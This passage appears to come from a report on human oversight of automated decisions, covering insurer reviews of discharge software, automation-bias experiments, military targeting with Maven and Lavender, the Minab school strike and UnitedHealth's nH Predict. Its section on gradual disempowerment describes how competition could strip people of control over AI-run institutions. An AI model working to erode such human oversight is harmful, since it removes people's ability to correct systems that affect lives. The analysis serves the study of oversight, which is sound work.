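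Whether it is right depends on how much harm an error does and who bears that harm. If a physician's hour costs $100, catching one more error costs $540 before the software improves and $5,400 afterwards. If sending someone home too early does $10,000 worth of harm on average, the longer review is worth paying for in both cases. But the insurer doesn't bear all of that harm, because most patients never appeal and somebody else may pay for the broken hip. If an error costs the insurer only $1,000 on average, it will keep the longer review while the software is wrong 3% of the time and cut the review once the software improves. After the improvement, the insurer would have to bear at least 54% of the harm, up from 5.4%, for the longer review to save it money.

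The insurer's incentive may be even worse than this, because it stops paying for the clinic when the stay ends. If a wrong recommendation to end a stay saves it $3,000 in fees and later costs it $1,000, it loses $2,000 whenever a physician catches the error. It would have a financial reason to cut review even if its physicians worked for free. Catching an error in the patient's favour saves the insurer money, so it might pay for careful checks on stays that look too long.

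The example leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. Suppose physicians who take five minutes also override 1% of the correct recommendations, while those who take ten seconds hardly ever do. The longer review would then add about ten errors a day. When the software is wrong 3% of the time, that cuts the net reduction in errors from fifteen a day to about five. When it is wrong 0.3% of the time, the longer review corrects 1.5 more errors a day but adds ten, so patients would be better off with the shorter review.

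A low average error rate can also hide where the remaining errors are. The last three a day might mostly affect people who live alone, for instance. Carefully reviewing only those people's files would then take much less time per error caught than carefully reviewing all 1,000. Rare errors are probably harder to notice too. A physician with forty cases a day would see a wrong recommendation about once a day at the higher error rate and about once every eight working days at the lower one. If she became less watchful as a result, she would catch fewer than 60% of the errors, and each one caught would take even more than 54 hours of review.

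### Does hurry make people follow bad advice?

The example assumes that reviewers in a hurry catch far fewer errors. Experiments support this only in part. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. If an expert puts a sample above 25% when it is really below, the test may give a false negative and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

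Automation bias, here meaning that an expert switched from their own correct answer to the AI's wrong one, occurred equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) each. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase.

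The AI's estimates made the experts more accurate on average. The countdown made their unaided estimates worse, but this effect was less evident when they had the AI's help. An organisation that needs fast answers may therefore get better ones by using software, even though the software sometimes misleads experts.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles, usually with the option of asking an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, having the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when its answers were wrong. People were also more confident with the assistant, although about half of its answers were wrong.

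In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the assistant, the time limit did not increase how often they followed wrong advice (74.6% of the time without the limit, 72.3% with it), but they followed correct advice less often (80.3% without, 67.4% with). Time pressure may have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, but the drop for correct advice was not statistically significantly larger than the drop for wrong advice.

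The researchers then pooled the three experiments and looked at cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. Under time pressure, the share of these cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. People under time pressure rejected bad advice almost as often as those without it, but they were less likely to find the right answer themselves.

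Gupta says of this result that a time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI, which is a fair report of the estimate. Those odds compare following the wrong advice with rejecting it and answering correctly, and they rose mainly because correct rejections became so rare. The number of people who followed bad advice can't have tripled, since about three quarters of people already did so without a time limit. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

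This finding matters more when the physician has to replace the software's answer with her own than in a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong "yes" gives the right "no". She may doubt that the man should go home on Friday but have no time to work out whether he needs another four days or four weeks.

Pay and feedback had the opposite effect in the third experiment. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, though they still followed most of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The physician has neither pay for accuracy nor feedback if the insurer rewards her for closing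 cases and never tells her what happened to the patients.

Neither experiment reproduced the conditions of a real review. Shaw and Nave's participants were not professionals working in their own field. The pathologists were, but they worked against a countdown, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that time pressure in a laboratory normally comes from the number of cases. They also had the whole image in front of them, whereas the physician has to open a file to find out about the stairs. A time limit probably does more harm when reviewers have to look elsewhere for the information they need.

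The experiments don't support a drop in errors caught as steep as the example's, from 60% to 10%, but a smaller drop would not make the longer review better value. If physicians caught 40% of errors in ten seconds, five-minute reviews would catch only six more errors a day at the 3% error rate, and each of those would take about 13 more hours of review. Evidence that hurrying does little harm therefore also supports cutting review time.

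### Competition and the need for people

An insurer that wants to keep the longer review may be unable to afford it. At $100 an hour, the extra 81 hours cost about $8,000 a day, and a rival that drops them can charge lower premiums. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this point to whole societies. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more control to AI, and states to face the same pressure from other states. They think people could lose their influence this way even if no AI system tries to seize power.

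People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also stay responsive because they cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI does this work instead, rulers lose a reason to care what security forces and officials would tolerate.

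The same thing can happen at the insurer. Its physicians can keep their formal authority and still sign every decision, yet lose most of their power over the organisation. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations in a day at five minutes each takes eleven physicians working eight hours. If several of them refuse to approve discharges they think are unsafe, the insurer has a serious problem. At ten seconds each, one physician can finish the work in under three hours, and the insurer only has to find one who doesn't object.

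Expecting automation can have some of the same effects before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals spend less on developing skills that they expect machines to replace. An insurer that plans to automate reviews in three years has little reason to train a new physician in rehabilitation now, and by then it may need the software because nobody has learned to do the work.

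This is a theory about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong each one is. They accept that societies which depended on people have still produced abhorrent results. States that needed soldiers conscripted them, for example, and employers that needed labour have used slaves. But they claim that this dependence sets a limit, because such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. Dependence on professionals similarly gives them some power over the outcome, and their professional values can influence whether they use it for the patient.

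### What might protect review

The most direct way to fix the problem in the worked example is to make the organisation pay for harm. If courts made the insurer pay the full $10,000 for each wrongful discharge, it would save money by keeping the longer review even after the software improved. Liability works less well when victims don't know that a decision was wrong or can't prove it, and a hurried review leaves them little evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that unresolved questions about liability for machines' errors are one reason why clinics do not yet let AI work alone. But an organisation may respond to those questions only by keeping a doctor's signature on the decision. If the law blames the doctor who signed, the insurer can still save money by shortening the review, because she bears the risk.

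Organisations also have a reason of their own to keep review, but mainly to catch the errors that harm them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a news report that Klarna, a payments company, was hiring customer service agents because AI had not performed well enough on calls. Klarna's customers could tell when a call went badly, and they could complain or shop elsewhere. A patient about to lose his place in a clinic can't easily change insurers that week. A lender has a strong reason to catch bad loans, because it loses the money, but it may never find out about a good borrower it wrongly rejected. An army likewise has stronger reasons to avoid wasting missiles or hitting its own troops than to find out that it has misidentified a civilian.

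Concern for its reputation can also make an organisation care about harm to outsiders, if the harm becomes known. An insurer may lose more business over one death after a careless discharge than over a thousand unnecessary nights in a clinic. Fear of bad publicity could also lead it to review the cases that would look worst in a newspaper, which are not always those where the software is most likely to be wrong.

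Regulation can deal with the competitive pressure itself, because if every insurer has to give reviewers enough time, none loses business to a rival by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and in the example the cost of catching an error rises tenfold as the software improves. A rule that only requires a physician to review each case would allow a ten-second review. A minimum time would be harder to evade, but it would also force physicians to spend five minutes on cases that need one. Armed forces are harder to regulate in this way because no regulator can make an enemy slow down too.

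Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret how a technology affects them, organise against it and sometimes change its course. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

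The criticism is partly fair. Organised opposition could make it harder to cut review, and a forecast that ignores it will be too confident. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and refusals to follow orders, and they worry that these will lose force once institutions no longer need the people who take part. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it will succeed. People also have to notice a change before they can resist it. Patients are unlikely to notice that each review now takes ten seconds, though they would notice if the insurer dismissed all its physicians.

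The physicians would notice. If one of them slows down to read properly, her other patients wait or go home with their files unread. If all eleven refuse to sign more files than they can read, the insurer has to hire more physicians or accept a backlog. They can put that pressure on the insurer only while it still needs eleven physicians.

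## Did military checks hold in AI-assisted targeting?

Armed forces have also cut reviewers. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, once had ten people working to reduce harm to civilians. The Pentagon cut that team to one person before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. A military database still listed the school as part of a base. The staff cuts are only one possible explanation, because several other checks should also have stopped the attack.

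### What should stop a bad strike

Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the proportionality rule, also requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a building that civilians normally use is helping the enemy, they must presume that it isn't, and the treaty lists schools as an example. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own law-of-war principles require its forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians. People can disagree about how much checking is feasible in given circumstances. A government planning a first strike can choose when to begin, so it can allow more time for checking than troops under fire, who may have only minutes.

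A commander is responsible for the attacks she orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be liable for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. This gives her a reason to find out how her staff choose targets. But the doctrine applies to crimes, so it may not cover a case in which every subordinate made an honest mistake.

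Most of the checking happens along the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a possible target to approving and carrying out a strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* lists the traditional participants: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Any of them might notice a mistake, but they protect civilians much less if they all rely on the same information. For example, if five reviewers each missed 20% of errors and looked for evidence separately, all five would miss about one error in 3,000. They could easily all miss the same error if they read the same outdated entry.

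Civilian-harm teams are supposed to bring in other information. They map where civilians live and work, estimate how many people are near a target and suggest ways to attack it that are less dangerous to civilians. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Its 2022 plan also provided for red teams, independent groups that look for signs that planners have misidentified a target. According to ProPublica, the idea was to place civilian-harm specialists inside the targeting teams.

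The best-known American rule on machines and force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, so the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a person to approve every shot. It was also written for weapons, and applies rather poorly to software that only helps staff draw up a list of targets. An officer may well comply with the directive even if he approves a missile strike on a building from that list after ten seconds' thought.

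### Petrov and the Vincennes

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and no other source confirmed the launches. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

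Petrov's account fits poorly with the view that military training produces good judgement. He told the BBC thirty years later that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, while his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that a different officer in his place would have reported an attack.

The crew of the USS Vincennes acted contrary to their ship's data when they shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, told the captain that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

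Petrov had specific reasons to doubt the alarm and compared it with other evidence. The Vincennes crew expected an attack and misread the evidence against it. Telling officers to be more suspicious of machines would have helped in Petrov's case, but it would not have stopped the Vincennes crew from shooting down the airliner.

A more recent accident shows that noticing an error may not stop it. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they had identified it as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the cruiser's carrier group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when their military lawyer noticed that the supposed missile now had a friendly label.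 The ship was then asked by radio to stop shooting, but the officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### Lavender and the limits that commanders set

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation into a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that the software scored residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it was a man's, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

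If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove some of the women but none of the men who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. A real check would have taken much more work. At the officers' pace of 20 seconds per name, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 200 hours. At the 20 minutes the insurer's physician needs for a file, it would take more than 12,000 hours.

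The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. Part of the disagreement may exist because officers did not always follow those directives. But the two sides also disagree about what Lavender does, and outsiders have no access to the records that might settle the question.

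Even if the officers are right, their deference to Lavender may explain less of the killing than the limits their commanders set. Abraham's sources said the number of people on the list depended on the score commanders chose as the cut-off for a militant. They also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians when the target was one junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 when it was a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military says it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage for each target.

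Suppose an analyst had ignored Lavender, spent an hour investigating a man and correctly confirmed that he was a junior militant. Under a limit of 15 civilian deaths, the army could still have bombed his home with 15 other people inside. Protecting those people would have required a lower limit, which the analyst had no authority to set.

Careless review still matters under this explanation, because a high casualty limit makes each mistaken identity more deadly. With 10% errors and 15 bystanders in each home, one strike in ten would kill an innocent man and 15 bystanders but no militant. But senior officers set the cut-off score and the casualty limit, and they belong to the same profession as the analysts, so professional values can't be much of a check if people expect them only from the most junior officer in the chain.

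### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab was once part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to a CNN investigation relayed by the Romanian channel Antena 3.

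An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but the notes went into a system with no connection to the main intelligence database that planners use to choose targets, so that database still classified the site as a Guard facility. Staff looked at the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. The painted walls were already visible in 2018, and nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

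In late February 2026, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Analysts had to hurry to update thousands of records before the strikes, and they did not finish. They first updated records on mobile targets and sites that posed the greatest threat to American forces, such as missile launchers, and left fixed sites like the one in Minab until later, according to CNN's account as summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

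Planners assembled the targets in the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and lets staff follow an operation from choosing targets to directing forces. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Maven cut much of that work to a few minutes. The school, still under its old classification, was recommended as a target for the first day.

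The same officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site either. These reviews were not required but had become routine in recent years. Commanders had too few of these specialists after the cuts, and had decided not to involve them in planning the operation.

Two Tomahawk missiles then hit the school and its grounds. According to *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a news agency report in ABC Color, the dead were 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

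Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon began its investigation in March and nearly finished it months ago, according to people familiar with it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections, but the report had still not appeared by 27 November. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, linked the damage to an American attack when he testified to Congress in May, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

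In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The officials who spoke to reporters had taken part in the investigation or the decisions, so they could know what happened. Some may also have wanted to shift blame, for example from their own office to a software company or from analysts to commanders.

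### Did staff trust the software too much or ignore its warnings?

Bloomberg's sources describe a typical error of omission by staff who relied on Maven. CNN's sources say instead that the Pentagon's targeting system carried warnings that some Iranian records were years out of date and needed checking, and that a senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the list. By their account, senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of the three sources say the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

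Both accounts could be true. Commanders may have approved old records without scrutiny at one stage, while staff who later saw the targets in Maven assumed they had already been checked. Nobody has said publicly whether the people working in Maven could see the warnings. An early check can do harm if it makes people later in the process less careful.

If staff trusted Maven too much, training like that [given to West Point cadets](#) might help prevent another mistake.

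 It would do little about commanders who saw a warning and signed anyway, because they were ignoring a machine rather than deferring to one.

The warnings may also have been too common to be much use. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried the same notice that the record was old. Most of those sites would still be bases, and an officer could not tell from the notice which one had become a school. He would have to delay all 600, have an analyst recheck each one, or accept the risk. If each recheck took two hours, a team of fifty analysts would need fifteen eight-hour days to get through 3,000 records.

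The need for speed better excuses limited checks on mobile targets than on fixed ones. A missile launcher can drive away within the hour, so waiting for another photograph may mean losing it, but a building that has stood in the same place since 2013 will still be there on the fourth day of the war. Planners could reply that the people and equipment inside might leave after the first bombs, and that an attack meant to paralyse an enemy works best if everything is hit at once. Those are real military reasons for haste, but because the United States chose when the war began, they support checking the fixed sites beforehand.

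A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts provide for. After the strike, Palantir built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work, and it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the staff's expectation was technically reasonable, although they were wrong about what the product did at the time. It doesn't show that the company had earlier failed in a duty.

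The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, said nothing excuses a command from verifying its own intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the armed forces were short of trained reviewers well before the recent cuts.

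### The people who were no longer there

Nobody knows whether a civilian-harm review would have saved the school. The reviewers would have had a good chance of saving it, because they look specifically for civilians, and the school operated openly and was visible in images that anyone could buy. But they might have relied on the same database as everyone else, or raised a doubt that a commander dismissed.

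If the planners asked for the review at all, the number of reviewers would have greatly affected how carefully they could check each target. Over ten eight-hour working days, a team of ten could have spent 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had less than five minutes for each. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of Centcom's positions to help with the Iran campaign, so the actual time per target may lie in between.

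The Pentagon also cut civilian protection staff outside Centcom. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises American forces. The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth's Pentagon also fired the military's top lawyers (The Intercept, 2026), and the Army announced that it would make training in the law of war optional (The Intercept, 2025). The Daily Herald reported that Hegseth had let commanders approve strikes without higher-level authorisation, a step some military leaders had found slow and bureaucratic.

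The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, examined the 2022 plan for protecting civilians. By February 2025, officials had mostly completed seven of its eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. Then senior civilians proposed shrinking or abolishing much of the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but offices had stopped much of the work, without a formal order, because they expected to lose this check. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and for red-team instructors, and one command had given up most of its specialists by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

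Restoring the staff of early 2025 would restore an incomplete check. The inspector general found slow hiring, a shortage of trained people and poor guidance from the steering committee while the programme still had political support. In February 2025, Centcom's rules on civilian harm were still a draft. In July, Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, and their colleagues asked Hegseth whether Centcom had finished the rules before the war.

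Many professionals inside the military opposed the cuts. Centcom's leaders told Hegseth's staff in a memo that the programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to Defense One (2026), and the Joint Staff rejected a claim that it was redundant. Their reasons were practical as well as moral. Officers told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions, damage alliances and give the enemy propaganda. These professionals could argue for the programme, but they did not control its budget. The Advocate reports that in April 2026, after the strike, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme. But when the inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department complied with the law, Colby's office did not agree that it needed one.

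The remaining staff have turned to AI. The Center of Excellence built an assistant that analyses data about the civilians in an area, and in one Army exercise it cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool in Maven gave civilians a better layer of protection. Such tools could help if they let officers assess targets that nobody would otherwise have assessed, but their value also depends on which data they search. An assistant that searched only the main database would have repeated that the school was a Guard facility, while one that also searched the separate system might have found the analyst's 2019 note in seconds.

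### A false report about a Chinese ship

In January 2026, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, Hegseth published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, with a memo directing the department to become "AI-first". He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Within five months, more than 1.3 million of them had used the department's own AI service.

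That spring, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.

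Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the information behind the report, found it was wrong and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false", and another thought it had almost started a war.

The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. A rough answer in a chat window looks like it needs checking, but the same answer in the usual format, from a known command, looks like an analyst has already checked it. Readers of intelligence reports rely on that format because they can't redo everybody's work. Their habit of trusting colleagues would have led them to trust the chatbot, possibly without knowing that anyone had used one.

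This was hardly a success for the system, because the check came so late that a slightly faster operation might have gone ahead before it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification steps the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. Officials may have followed a required procedure, or one of them may have become suspicious, and the military could rely only on the procedure to work again. The story also rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not commented. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to have full access to investigate both this case and Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

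### Knowing about an error and being able to stop it

In 2019, an analyst saw that the site at Minab had changed and wrote it down, but those notes could not reach the target list. The commanders who approved the list seven years later had the power to remove the school from it, but they may have known only that its record was old. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the analyst had access to the facts and the commanders had causal power. More vigilance from the analyst would have changed nothing unless it included pursuing the correction into another office's database, perhaps for years.

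Petrov could see the alarm and judge it against what he knew of the system, and his superiors were waiting for his assessment. Both his judgement and his position were unusual. The Soviet military had put an officer between the satellites and the people who would decide whether to retaliate. An equally sceptical officer without the right to call an alarm false could not have done the same.

The officials who stopped the boarding also had access to the evidence and the power to act on it. Unlike the people approving targets in Iran, they had one ship to consider rather than 1,000 sites, and a mistake could have meant fighting China, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to check carefully. A single building on a long list does not get that attention, although more than 150 people died in this one. Military review probably works best for unusual decisions that frighten senior officers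 and worst for routine ones, which software has increased the most.

Individual vigilance is a poor substitute for institutional review, but review also depends on people who care whether its conclusions are right. They must design a process that connects the databases, give reviewers enough time, and refuse to sign for a target that nobody has checked. The warnings CNN described were an institutional check, and they failed because the officers with authority to waive them did so. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's reviewers also had to complete a formal step, which they did in 20 seconds.

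These cases can't show how often military checks work, because journalists hear about disasters and narrow escapes but seldom about a targeting officer who removes a clinic from a list. Better records could answer the question, but the Pentagon abandoned the database that would have held them. In May, Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, has recorded hundreds of incidents there.

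## Did clinical judgement hold inside health insurers?

Better records exist for health insurers than for armed forces, because American regulators collect figures on how often insurers refuse to pay for care and how often patients win on appeal. Most of these figures concern Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays a private plan a set amount for each member, and the plan must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. The plan has more of that money left when its members use less care.

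### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Traditional Medicare usually lets patients have their treatment and checks the bill afterwards. Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer has to approve the treatment in advance. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how prior authorisation works at the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

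Suppose a woman has broken her hip, and her hospital doctor wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy after a hospital stay. The hospital sends her details to the insurer online or by phone. The insurer's software may approve the request at once or pass it to a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer or a contractor. All three insurers told the Senate investigators that software can only approve requests, and that a doctor must make any final denial on medical grounds. That doctor works from the file and normally never meets the patient.

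If the insurer refuses, the woman can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the case goes to an independent reviewer that Medicare hires, and after that she can appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals council and a federal court. When an insurer stops paying for a stay that has already begun, as in the invented physician's case, the patient can appeal to a separate outside review organisation.

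An insurer can save a lot by sending patients home from hospital instead of to a nursing facility. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, while thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. Some of those savings may not have harmed patients. The Senate report cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better.

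### Predicting the day a patient should go home

In 2020, UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth, whose software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken and several others filed against UnitedHealth, the software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, then estimates a length of stay and a target date for going home. The Senate investigators obtained one forecast of 16.6 days. According to that patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further payment on the 17th day.

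A forecast can be correct on average and still give the wrong date for most patients. If 100 similar patients need 17 days on average, some will be ready to leave after ten days and others after thirty. A nurse can use the forecast as a rough guide, but she then has to find out how long her own patient needs.

According to the complaint, which cites reporting by the news site STAT, UnitedHealth gave its staff almost no freedom to do this. The company allegedly set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the number of days the software projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023.

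One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not have given anyone even one extra day. If it applied to the total for 100 patients, they would have had 17 extra days to share out, plus any days left over from patients who recovered early. A conscientious nurse could then have moved days from one patient to another, but could have added very few to the total.

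A target like this would also hide the software's mistakes. If the insurer stops paying on the projected day and most patients then leave, their stays will match the forecasts even if they needed another week, and the model will look very accurate in the insurer's own data. If the insurer then added those stays to the database, the software would use them as evidence of how long people take to recover.

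UnitedHealth rejects most of this account. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the 1% target, the disciplining of staff and the complaint's description of the software. Even if the company is right that nH Predict never formally decided anything, the software could still have influenced coverage decisions if staff had to defend every departure from its predicted date.

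Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He could not begin physiotherapy until the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, the physiotherapist's notes recorded weakness and paralysis, and UnitedHealth did not read them, which the company denies. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

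### Why did denials rise?

UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. Its denial rate for all kinds of facility care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Medicare's admission criteria hardly changed over this period, apart from some temporary loosening during the pandemic, and Senate investigators found no sign that members' need for this care had fallen. A change in the insurer, its tools or the requests it received is probably a better explanation than nurses and doctors becoming nine times stricter of their own accord in three years.

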